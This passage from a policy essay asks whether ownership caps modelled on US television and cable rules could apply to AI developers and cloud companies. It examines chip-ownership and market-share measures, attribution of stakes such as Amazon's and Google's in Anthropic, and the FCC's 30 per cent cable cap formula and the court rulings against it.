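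Barnett accepts an important exception. An integrated company may be able to shut out an equally efficient rival by making it enter two markets at once. Microsoft did something like this in the 1990s, when it built its own web browser into Windows and restricted how Netscape could distribute a competing one. Netscape's browser also threatened Windows itself, because programmers might have started writing software for the browser instead. A cloud company could have a similar motive if a successful developer looked likely to build its own data centres and compete for cloud customers. The Chicago argument is weakest in that situation, which the largest developers are moving towards.

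Barnett finds little sign of such exclusion in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI was good at building models, and Microsoft supplied money and computing that ordinary venture investors might have refused to provide because of the risk. OpenAI later won the right to buy computing elsewhere and did so. Microsoft also backed competing developers, including Mistral and Inflection. Between July 2019 and December 2025, 13 large technology companies had a combined 648 investments in AI firms, with some firms counted more than once because several companies invested in them. Most of these firms make applications or software tools, where one company is unlikely to dominate.

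Barnett asks anyone who wants to restrict such partnerships to show how an independent developer could otherwise have entered the market as quickly. This is a fair test for a ban like Ramzanali's, but it is hard to pass because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Microsoft.

The history of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI supports case-by-case review as well as fixed limits. OpenAI first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud. The FTC demanded information about the deal in January 2024, and that July, while regulators were looking into the relationship, Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing in January 2025. The companies also had business reasons to loosen their ties, since OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft was providing. But if the scrutiny helped, it did so without a fixed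 limit.

Barnett also argues that Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its office software is good for customers, and that Google or Amazon could offer similar bundles. They could, but an independent developer with no office software or cloud business could not. Barnett replies that antitrust law protects competition rather than particular competitors. That reply will not satisfy someone who wants many independent developers for political as well as economic reasons, because the market could stay competitive with only three or four integrated companies.

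Case-by-case review also has a gap that matters more for AI than for television. Broadcasters grow mainly by buying stations, which requires the FCC's consent, but an AI company can grow by building, which leaves no deal to review. It can also absorb a rival without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and senior staff and licensed its technology, for more than $1 billion in total, according to press reports. British, German and European Union regulators looked into the arrangement, but none took it further. Barnett presents the deal as a response to Inflection's need for money. That may be right, but the deal still removed an independent developer.

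### Rules that cover only some competitors

A limit can also handicap the companies it covers. *Regulating Media Ownership for a Competitive World*, a briefing from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group generally sceptical of regulation, makes this argument about television. In 2025 Fox broadcast the Super Bowl over the air, and the streaming services Tubi and Fubo also carried it. Fox's stations counted towards a national cap while the streaming services faced no limit, so a broadcaster could not merge as freely as its competitors for viewers and advertisers.

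An AI limit could create the same imbalance. Ramzanali's draft law would split up Amazon but spare Meta, which keeps its data centres private. An American law might also bind American companies and leave their Chinese competitors free to integrate. Lawmakers could extend the rule to private data centres, but they would have much less power over Chinese companies.

The argument is for equal treatment, which does not always mean fewer rules. The International Center for Law & Economics prefers antitrust enforcement, but says any ownership limits should depend on a company's combined share of broadcasting, cable and streaming. Such a cap would address the complaint about fairness, but it would be harder to calculate.

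### Rivalry among AI developers in 2026

The case for waiting is stronger if AI companies are competing hard, and several signs suggest they are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. OpenAI has also lost its early lead in selling access to models, and in November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best model second overall.

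Customers can also use models that they download and run themselves. Barnett compares these to Android, the phone software that Google gave to manufacturers. Nokia's Symbian system had 37 per cent of the smartphone market in early 2009 and 4 per cent five years later. Android shows how quickly a free product can displace a leader, but it also made Google the new leader, so free distribution can still leave one company dominant.

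Companies already use downloadable models commercially. The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the American companies adopting Chinese models. The Republican chairs of two House committees sponsored the report and want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That restriction would remove some of the competition that makes an ownership limit seem unnecessary.

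All this evidence is about models, and it applies much less to chips and cloud computing, because the competing models mostly run on equipment from the same few suppliers. Competition between developers can even strengthen those suppliers, since every developer needs more computing power to compete. Barnett likewise finds that the AI industry becomes more concentrated further from the user. A regulator could reasonably leave models alone and still examine cloud deals closely.

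### What a regulator can ask for in return

The main objection to case-by-case review is that it lets officials trade approval for concessions. A company that needs a merger approved has a reason to please them. If it makes a concession to get the deal through, it has little reason to sue afterwards, so courts may never consider whether the demand was lawful. The danger is greatest when the company publishes news or opinions, because the concession may concern what it publishes.

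Critics say the FCC already uses its powers this way. Truthout's *Trump's FCC Considers Supercharging Corporate TV Consolidation* quotes Free Press accusing Carr of using licences and mergers "to exert total control over the media". After the vote to repeal the cap, Free Press said that Carr wanted more mergers among companies that Trump regards as allies. *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) quotes an expert who warned that the change would let Carr shake down broadcasters.

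The most detailed accusation comes from ABC, which told the FCC in July 2026 that the agency had ordered early reviews of its eight station licences because the administration disliked its programmes (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). When the FCC began the reviews in April, Trump was calling for ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke, but the FCC said its reason was the company's diversity, equity and inclusion practices. Brookings' *The Trump FCC’s regulatory guile* (2026) reports that ABC and its parent, Disney, have since sued under the First Amendment. It adds that the FCC has given up its independence from the White House and that Carr openly admits it.

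The FCC opened a proceeding on a complaint that CBS had distorted the news by editing an interview with Kamala Harris, and Trump said the network should lose its licence. At the time, CBS's parent, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval to merge with the film company Skydance. *Carr Defends GOP FCC Nominee, Paramount-Skydance Review* (Neenan, 2026) reported that Carr was still defending that review in November 2026.

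Carr responds that the FCC is only trying to restore the public-interest duty that broadcasters accepted in return for free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars. He says the new approach to mergers lets everyone affected be heard before the agency decides. His argument explains why the FCC may set conditions for broadcasters, but not what the public interest requires of them. A broadcaster that cannot tell what the standard requires may decide it is safest to avoid annoying the government. *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (Coats, 2026) reports that Gomez has called for a defined standard.

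A fixed cap would not have prevented these disputes. The ABC reviews depend on the FCC's power over licences, which it had under the cap and will keep without it. The cap may have increased the agency's leverage over Nexstar, which needed a waiver as well as the usual approval and promised more local news while seeking them. That promise may benefit viewers, but it shows that a merger review can influence what a station broadcasts. The repeal removes the need for a waiver, though it also allows more large deals that will need the FCC's consent. A cap eliminates this bargaining power only for deals above the limit, and only if officials cannot waive it.

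Who reviews a deal may matter more than whether there is a numerical cap. American antitrust officials generally must persuade a judge to block a merger, whereas a broadcaster needs the FCC's approval to complete one. Judges can also stop a deal that officials favour, as one did with Nexstar. AI companies hold no broadcasting licences, so case-by-case review under antitrust law would give officials less leverage over them than the FCC has over broadcasters.

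But antitrust is only one way a government can put pressure on a company. The US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows that AI developers face pressure like the broadcasters did. One federal court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech by labelling it a supply-chain risk, although an appeals court upheld a parallel label, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A new AI regulator that could withhold approval from developers under a vague public-interest standard would give officials another way to pressure them.

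## What would be counted, and who would count as the owner

A cap needs one measure of size and one rule about whose assets count, whereas a regulator that reviews deals one at a time can weigh different evidence in each case. Companies will fight over both the measure and the rule. The Nexstar deal shows how much the measure matters. The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026) supports approval by pointing to the merged company's share of stations, which is under 15 per cent, although its reach under the legal measure is 54.5 per cent.

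### The trouble with reach

In comments cited in the FCC's draft repeal order, Sinclair, another large station group, objected that the cap treats an owner at the limit as if it had 39 per cent of the national audience. Entravision, which also owns stations, argued that reach is a very inaccurate measure of viewing. Both are right, though they had an interest in repeal.

The best argument for using reach is its simplicity. Anyone with a list of stations and Nielsen's household figures can check the sum. A hit programme cannot push its owner over the cap, and a company knows before signing a deal whether the deal will break the limit.

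Reach would not work as the measure for an AI cap, because almost anyone with an internet connection can open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each developer would reach nearly the whole country and immediately exceed any cap. The cap would have to measure what companies own or what people use. The table lists the main candidates.

| Measure | Who could report it | How a company could lower its figure |
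|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Chip sellers, data-centre owners | Move data centres into joint ventures, or lease the chips |
| Chips used, including rented ones | Cloud companies, developers | Let a cloud company run the model and take a share of the revenue |
| Number of models | Developers | Release one model instead of several |
| Computing used in training | Only the developer | Shift work from the final training run to other stages |
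| Capability | Independent testers | Keep the best model private |
| Number of users | Developers | Sell through other companies' products |
| Tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes | Developers, cloud companies | Change how the model divides up text |
| Spending | Developers, cloud companies | Bundle the model with other software at no separate charge |

### Counting chips

Chips are the part of AI most like broadcast stations, because they are physical and a handful of companies sell them. The best public figures are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Google has computing power equal to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. It estimates that Microsoft had about 17 per cent at the end of 2025, Amazon 12, Meta just over 10 and Oracle 5.

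Epoch AI compares chips by dividing each one's peak speed at one kind of arithmetic by the H100's. One of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI warns that the conversion leaves out memory and software, and works better for training models than for running them. A law that adopted this unit would give companies a reason to buy chips that score badly on it but perform well in practice. The unit would also become outdated, as the UHF discount did once stations went digital.

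Ownership is also hard to define. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria. Outside investors co-own some of the data centres that xAI uses, and will co-own Hyperion, a site that Meta is building. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house chips, and a regulator could plausibly count the leased chips as either Broadcom's or Anthropic's.

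Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company, but they could instead be credited to the developer that uses them. The choice matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five developers were using in December 2025, again in H100 equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million.

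A developer's share depends on which chips the total includes. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's share of all working AI chips is 10 to 15 per cent. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were already running. Many of the world's AI chips do other jobs, such as choosing which adverts and posts people see on Instagram. If a regulator left those chips out and compared only the five developers, OpenAI would have 28 per cent and Google DeepMind 26. A 20 per cent cap would therefore catch both companies or neither, depending on whether the total includes those other chips.

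Rentals can also change a developer's share quickly. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If the December figures credited that site to Anthropic instead of xAI, Anthropic's share of the five developers' total would rise from 19 per cent to 24. That would put it over a 20 per cent cap without either company buying or building anything.

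Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue when Microsoft runs its models, but it does not control the machines. Epoch thinks counting these machines would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent, and at most 50 per cent.

These estimates are too loose to justify ordering a company to sell anything. Google DeepMind's 90 per cent range runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch infers the numbers from electricity use and spending. A cap on chips would first need compulsory reporting. It would also need a rule on which countries' chips to count. The FCC measured a broadcaster's reach as a share of American households, but American companies build data centres abroad, and Epoch's ownership figures do not show which country the chips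 are in.

### Counting models

Counting models would be easy but almost meaningless. OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, offers hundreds of them, and a model's importance depends mostly on how widely it is used.

The computing used to train a model is a limited guide to its importance, because only the developer knows the figure and it leaves out much of the work behind the model. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

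Test scores can rank models by capability, but they do not add up to 100 per cent, so a cap could not limit a developer to, say, 30 per cent of capability. A regulator could still use scores to decide which developers a cap covers, then measure their shares in some other way.

### Counting use

Counting users would be familiar from television, but much AI use now comes from software rather than people. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, account for 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, about seven times what people use directly. OpenRouter is only one channel, but a count of people would miss most of the activity there.

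Many customers use more than one developer's products, and a cap could count them towards every developer they use or only towards their main one. American television counted a household towards every owner with a station in its market, so owners' shares could add up to far more than 100 per cent. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey of companies that use AI agents. It found that 75 used OpenAI's platform and 45 used Anthropic's, with companies that used both counted twice. Asked for their main platform, 53 named OpenAI's and 18 named Anthropic's. OpenAI's lead is less than two to one by the first method and nearly three to one by the second.

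Measuring share by spending avoids double counting, because each dollar goes to one supplier, but it understates the use of downloadable models, which are cheap. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports Menlo's finding that, among American companies, downloadable models handled 19 per cent of tokens in September 2026 but received only 4 per cent of spending. Their average price was $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models, which accounts for the whole gap.

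| | Share of tokens | Price per million tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable models | 19% | $0.13 | 4% |
| Closed models | 81% | $0.70 | 96% |

The choice of market also affects whether a developer exceeds a cap. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, received 61 per cent of the money companies spent on downloadable models. If a regulator treated these models as a separate market, Moonshot would be far over any likely cap. The same money is about 2.4 per cent of all model spending.

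Whether a downloadable model should count towards its developer's share depends on the purpose of the cap. If the purpose is to protect application makers from being cut off or overcharged, the model should not count, because a developer cannot take back a model people have already downloaded. It should still be included in the market total, since it gives customers an alternative. If the worry is that one company's beliefs will shape what millions of people read, the model should count wherever it runs. Nobody could measure that use properly, because the developer does not see what happens on other people's servers.

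A developer's own applications are harder still to count, because Menlo's market shares cover only spending on APIs. Anthropic need not sell any API access when Claude Code, its coding agent, uses Claude. According to Menlo, sales of the AI labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. If a developer drew customers away from a start-up like Windsurf and into its own coding tool, its share of API spending would fall while its control of the market grew. A cap on API spending would reward the conduct that worries Ramzanali and Rajan. The regulator could correct for this by counting the developer's own applications at the price an outsider would pay for the same tokens, but it would need access to the company's internal accounts.

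A company can also use AI heavily without selling much of it. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI computing power but has no cloud business. Its Llama models account for about 7 per cent of spending on downloadable models, or 0.3 per cent of all model spending. A cap on chips might therefore affect Meta even though a cap on sales would not.

### Three caps on the same industry

The next table applies caps of 20, 30 and 39 per cent to the best available figures. The 20 per cent cap is a round number for illustration, 30 per cent was the limit on cable subscribers, and 39 per cent is the old television limit.

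| What is counted | Largest shares | Over 20% | Over 30% | Over 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Google 25%, Microsoft 17% | Google | None | None |
| AI chips used, out of all working chips, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | OpenAI 10–15% | None | None | None |
| AI chips used, out of five developers' total, end of 2025 (calculated from Epoch AI) | OpenAI 28%, Google 26%, Anthropic 19% | OpenAI, Google | None | None |
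| Companies' API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | All three | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Companies' API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figures put Anthropic ahead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in OpenAI, and its survey puts OpenAI ahead. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, the executives in that survey expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each. With those shares, OpenAI would exceed a 39 per cent cap, while Anthropic could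 double its share and stay under it.

The surveys differ in method as well as sponsor. Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers and measured API spending, while a16z asked 100 executives at very large companies about their total spending on models. The results could therefore conflict even if both firms were honest. Investors currently gain by showing that their company has a large share, but under a cap they would gain by showing a small one, so a regulator could not rely on either survey.

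Market shares change quickly even in a single investor's figures. Menlo Ventures (2025) put OpenAI's share at half the market at the end of 2023 and a quarter by the middle of 2025. Those figures measure use and the later ones measure spending, so the series is not strictly continuous. Still, if Congress had passed a 39 per cent cap in late 2023 with OpenAI in mind, the company over the limit by 2025 would have been Anthropic. A 20 per cent cap in 2025 would have required Google to shrink, but a year later Google had lost more than half its share without regulatory intervention. Congress gave television owners two years to get back under the cap, and in that time the list of AI companies over a cap based on spending could change completely.

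Chip ownership changes much more slowly. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That stability makes chip ownership the most workable basis for a cap, provided companies have to report their holdings. It is also the measure on which the television cap of 39 per cent would restrict no company, so a cap on chips would have to be much lower to have any effect.

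### What counts as owning a station

The old American cap applied to any party with a "cognizable interest" in stations reaching too many households. An interest is cognizable if the FCC's attribution rule treats it as ownership. The cap also covered the party's shareholders, partners, officers and directors, so an owner could not avoid it by dividing stations among subsidiaries.

The FCC generally treats a holding of at least 5 per cent of a company's voting shares as ownership, or 20 per cent for certain passive investors such as banks and insurers. Directors and officers count as owners even if they hold no shares. Non-voting shares normally do not count, and neither do loans or notes convertible into shares until the holder converts them.

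Under the FCC's "equity/debt plus" rule, an investor can count as an owner even without votes. Its shares and loans together must exceed 33 per cent of everything invested in the station, and it must either supply more than 15 per cent of the station's weekly programmes or already own a media outlet in the same market. The rule therefore covers a supplier that finances its customer heavily enough to influence it, which is also the usual worry about cloud companies and AI developers.

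An interest that counts as ownership counts in full, so a company with 5 per cent of the votes in a station has all the households in that station's market added to its reach.

### Stations that someone else runs

Station groups found ways to run stations they did not own. Under a joint sales agreement, one company sells another station's advertising time. Under a shared services agreement, it supplies the other station with things like office staff, technical work or local news. Critics call the licence holder in such an arrangement a sidecar, meaning that it is attached to a larger company that makes the decisions.

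The FCC has struggled to decide when these contracts amount to ownership. In 2014 it decided to count a company as an owner of another television station in its market if the company sold more than 15 per cent of that station's advertising. In 2017, after a change of administration, it dropped the rule. It has not treated shared services agreements as ownership, although it can still find that a company has taken control of a station in practice.

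The FCC made such a finding in 2024 about WPIX, a New York station that Nexstar ran under a licence held by Mission Broadcasting. It proposed fines totalling about $1.8 million, and Nexstar disputed the finding. New York has around 6 per cent of the country's television households, so counting WPIX put Nexstar over the cap. When Nexstar later applied to buy Tegna, the cable company Optimum asked the FCC to enforce its rules on sidecars as a condition of approval. The Media Bureau adopted none of the conditions that opponents had proposed.

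If a cap ignores such contracts, companies have a reason to use them to get around it, but counting every contract would treat ordinary suppliers as owners. The FCC used a 15 per cent threshold to try to separate such contracts from ordinary supply agreements.

### The terms of AI partnerships

In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Besides the exclusive rights and spending commitments that worry Ramzanali, it found that the cloud companies had received rights to revenue and that the partners exchanged sensitive technical and business information.

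Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent. Google bought part of its stake in a $26 billion private sale alongside Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic therefore has investors at every level of its supply chain. Most of them could also gain from the success of its rivals.

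Since the FTC's study, exclusivity has weakened and spending commitments have grown. Anthropic now buys computing from several competing clouds and has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It owes this money only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, but must pay even if it does not use it. The Amazon commitment averages $11 billion a year over ten years.

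The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers, billing them and passing the money to Anthropic after taking a fee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). This arrangement is close to a joint sales agreement. These sales brought in 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft split them equally, each would account for just under 15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Almost any uneven split would put at least one of them above the FCC's old 15 per cent threshold.

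*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for chips. Broadcom is then a supplier, a lender and a shareholder, and an attribution rule based only on votes would not count any of these roles.

A regulator could not rely on published documents to find such ties. Anthropic blacked out the prices of its chips, the revenue targets that trigger Google's funding and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named in both sides' filings. Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to the network company Akamai appears in Akamai's filings but not in the prospectus.

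Less is public about OpenAI, which has not filed a prospectus. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally by a stock-news site, lists a $250 billion commitment by OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud. The site found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

### Amazon and Anthropic under the broadcasting tests

Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, sells Claude to its own cloud customers and offers a competing family of models called Nova. If the American broadcasting rules applied, Amazon would still not count as an owner of Anthropic. All of its shares are non-voting, so the 5 per cent test would not apply. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all, but the FCC does not count such notes until they are converted.

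The equity/debt plus rule comes closer. Amazon easily meets the rule's further condition. One Amazon site in Indiana held the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of Epoch's estimate of all the compute Anthropic was using, and Amazon also has its own models in the same market. But even 23.6 per cent falls short of the 33 per cent the rule requires.

Amazon would pass the Japanese test too, because it has no votes in Anthropic and the rules don't count contracts. The stricter threshold for stations in the same area, a tenth of the votes, seems the right comparison, since Amazon and Anthropic compete for the same customers. If Japan counted shares instead of votes, both Amazon and Google would be over the limit.

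Ramzanali's draft law is the only one of the three that might apply to Amazon. Even if Amazon converted all its notes, it would narrowly miss the main threshold of a quarter of Anthropic's stock, but it might fall under the clause on smaller stakes that come with access to sensitive information. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms and may learn things about its operations that help them compete.

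The broadcasting tests give a reasonable answer about control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that an entity belonging to its seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and that a separate trust can elect most of the board. Amazon cannot tell Anthropic what to build. If a cap is meant to stop one person or company from directing several leading developers, Amazon's stake does little harm.

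A test based on votes is much less satisfactory if the aim is to keep suppliers neutral. When a customer chooses Claude, Amazon may earn a sales fee, rent for the computing and a seventh of whatever the sale adds to Anthropic's value. It earns less from a developer in which it has no stake, so it has a reason to favour Anthropic when chips are short, whether or not its stake carries votes. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, said in November that the stakes create the deep conflicts that regulators had worried about.

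The FCC's practice of counting an interest in full would cause problems in AI, where several suppliers often invest in the same developer. In Menlo's 2026 figures, Anthropic had 55 per cent of API spending and Google had 9. If Google's 13.4 per cent stake in Anthropic counted as ownership, the FCC's method would give Google 64 per cent. Counting only 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's share would add 7 points and give Google 16 per cent, which is under even a 20 per cent cap. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so counting every stake in full would give it 86 per cent of the market before adding any models of its own.

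Proportional counting gives more sensible totals for a cap on shares. For a ban on owning two layers, which requires a yes-or-no answer about ownership, the equity/debt plus rule is a better model than a test of votes. An AI version might treat a supplier as an owner if it held at least 10 per cent of a developer's shares and loans, with or without votes, and also provided more than 15 per cent of its computing. Amazon would meet both conditions, and Google probably would too, but an investor that supplied no computing would not.

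Companies would design their deals around any such threshold, as the Anthropic contracts show. Amazon's notes convert only while its stake is 12 per cent or less, and Amazon kept that limit for the listing although it could have waived it. Google's agreement lets it buy fewer shares if the full purchase would take it past an agreed level, and put the rest of the money into a note. Under the FCC's 5 per cent test, neither company would need such arrangements, because non-voting shares do not count. A test that counted shares, loans and supply contracts together would be harder to avoid, because swapping a share for a note would leave the total unchanged.

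## How much of the market a rival needs

Once a regulator has decided what to count and whose holdings to add together, it has to choose a number for the cap. The television caps offer little help, because Congress chose 39 per cent to suit two existing owners. For cable television, however, the FCC did once calculate a cap. It estimated how many subscribers a new channel needed to survive, then limited each cable operator's size so that a refusal to carry the channel could not leave it with fewer. Setting a cap on AI companies would require a similar estimate of how much business a new developer needs to survive.

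### From 15 million subscribers to a 30 per cent cap

In the 1992 Cable Act, Congress told the FCC to make sure that no cable operator, or group of operators acting jointly, could "unfairly impede" the flow of programmes to viewers. In 1993 the FCC limited each operator to 30 per cent of the market, measured by the homes its cables passed. According to the FCC's *Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act of 1992* (1999), the agency later counted actual subscribers instead and included satellite customers in the total. An operator with no satellite business could then serve up to 36.7 per cent of cable subscribers.

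The calculation that the courts reviewed also dates from 1999. The FCC estimated that an average channel needed 15 million subscribers, or 18.56 per cent of the national total, which it rounded up to 20 per cent. It also estimated that a channel reached only about half the subscribers of the operators that carried it, because some systems had no room for it. A channel therefore needed access to operators serving 40 per cent of subscribers, which the FCC called the "open field". The FCC wanted this share to remain available even if the two largest operators both refused the channel, so those two could serve at most 60 per cent of subscribers between them, or 30 per cent each.

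The same steps work for any market. Let *m* be the share of all customers that a newcomer needs, *p* the proportion it can win among customers who are open to it, and *k* the number of large companies that might shut it out. The newcomer needs an open field of *m/p*, and the *k* companies can divide the rest:

cap = (1 − *m/p*) ÷ *k*

With *m* at 0.2, *p* at 0.5 and *k* at 2, the cap is 30 per cent. It would be 60 per cent if only one operator might refuse a channel, so the FCC's assumption that two might refuse halved the cap.

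### Why the courts rejected it

In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the FCC could stop a single cable operator from forcing a channel out of business. The court said that if a channel needed 40 per cent of the market open to it, as the FCC assumed, the evidence supported a cap of 60 per cent but nothing lower.

To justify the 30 per cent cap, the FCC had to explain why two operators would refuse the same channel. It suggested that they might collude, since the big operators also owned channels and had reasons to favour one another's channels. The judges found no evidence of this. The FCC also argued that two operators might separately reject a channel, but the act covered only unfair obstacles, and the judges saw nothing unfair in independent choices.

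The FCC tried again in 2008, this time assuming that only one operator would refuse. That change alone should have doubled the cap, but the agency arrived at the same 30 per cent. The D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009) sets out the new figures.

| | 1999 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers a channel needs | 15 million | 19.03 million |
| All subscribers | About 80 million | About 96 million |
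| Share a channel needs (*m*) | 18.56%, rounded to 20% | 19.8% |
| Share it reaches where carried (*p*) | 50% | 27.42% |
| Open field (*m/p*) | 40% | 72%, which the FCC put at 70% |
| Operators that might refuse (*k*) | 2 | 1 |
| Cap | 30% | 28%, which the FCC set at 30% |

The change in *p* accounts for the result. The FCC found that operators were putting new channels in digital packages that fewer households bought. If *p* had stayed at 50 per cent, the new cap would have been about 60 per cent. Next TV's *FCC Releases 30% Cable-Subscriber Cap Order* reported that the agency rounded 28 per cent up to 30 partly for consistency. By the FCC's figures, if an operator at the 30 per cent limit refused a channel, that channel would reach about 18.4 million subscribers, roughly 600,000 fewer than it needed.

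The FCC had again arrived at 30 percent, despite a new way of counting customers, a new assumption about refusals and a near halving of *p*. It may have reached that figure honestly each time, but the coincidence raises the suspicion that it chose its inputs to fit the answer. The judges were openly sarcastic about the coincidence.

The court struck down the cap mainly because the FCC had neglected competition from satellite television, which the 2001 ruling had told it to consider. Satellite companies served about a third of subscribers by then, and almost half of their customers had switched from cable. A cable operator that refused to carry a channel its customers wanted could lose them to satellite. The FCC's data on channel survival ended in 2001, and its estimate of *p* left out satellite.

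The formula can account for customers who switch operators. The 2008 cap rises from about 28 per cent to 31 per cent if a tenth of an operator's customers would leave for a rival that carried the channel, and to 55 per cent if half would. The FCC argued that few people would switch for a new channel because they could not judge it before watching it. The judges answered that channels advertise and offer previews online. The FCC had a point, since a channel that has never launched has no loyal viewers, but it offered no evidence of how many people would switch.

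### Surviving for how long?

Estimates of *m* varied even more widely. The FCC's *The Commission's Cable Horizontal and Vertical Ownership Limits* (2005) records that AT&T, then a cable operator, listed nearly 50 channels with fewer than 15 million subscribers, some of which had lasted more than five years with under 3 million. Channel owners gave much higher figures, mostly between 40 and 60 million, while opposing a proposal that could have made operators sell channels individually. Each side stood to benefit from its own estimate. The FCC surveyed channels to settle the question, but most returned little more than an address and a subscriber count.

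An FCC staff study looked instead at which channels had failed. It found that a channel growing at the average rate needed about 19 million subscribers after five years to have a 70 per cent chance of lasting that long. It needed 41.5 million to have the same chance of lasting ten years.

The FCC used the five-year figure. With the ten-year figure, the cap would have been about 14 per cent under the old *p* of 50 per cent, and no cap would have worked under the 2008 *p*, because even a channel that every operator carried would have reached only about 26 million subscribers. The right cap depended on how long the government wanted a newcomer to last, which is as much a political choice as an economic one.

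Some of AT&T's small channels, such as CNN International, were offshoots of big media companies that could afford to wait for an audience. The FCC replied that a rule that kept the market open only to channels with wealthy parent companies would defeat the purpose of the act. The same problem arises in AI, where Google and Meta can fund a model for years even if it doesn't pay for itself.

The FCC's *The Commission's Cable Horizontal and Vertical Ownership Limits* (2008) describes two other methods the agency considered. One was the standard theory of a dominant buyer that forces prices down by buying less. The FCC rejected it because cable operators negotiated privately with each channel, so there was no single market price to force down. The other was bargaining theory. The agency thought this theory showed the need for a cap, but could not use it to calculate a number from the evidence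 it had. AI developers and cloud companies also negotiate privately, so a regulator would probably face the same difficulty.

### The limit on an operator's own channels

The FCC's vertical limit let an operator fill at most 40 per cent of its channels with programming from companies in which it had a stake. The FCC gave no calculation to support that figure, and in 2001 the D.C. Circuit said the agency seemed to have "plucked the 40% limit out of thin air". The judges asked why 50 per cent would be too high and 30 too low. The FCC's evidence included a congressional report that some operators favoured their own channels, but another report found no such pattern among the five largest. The agency had also concluded that common ownership had improved cable programming.

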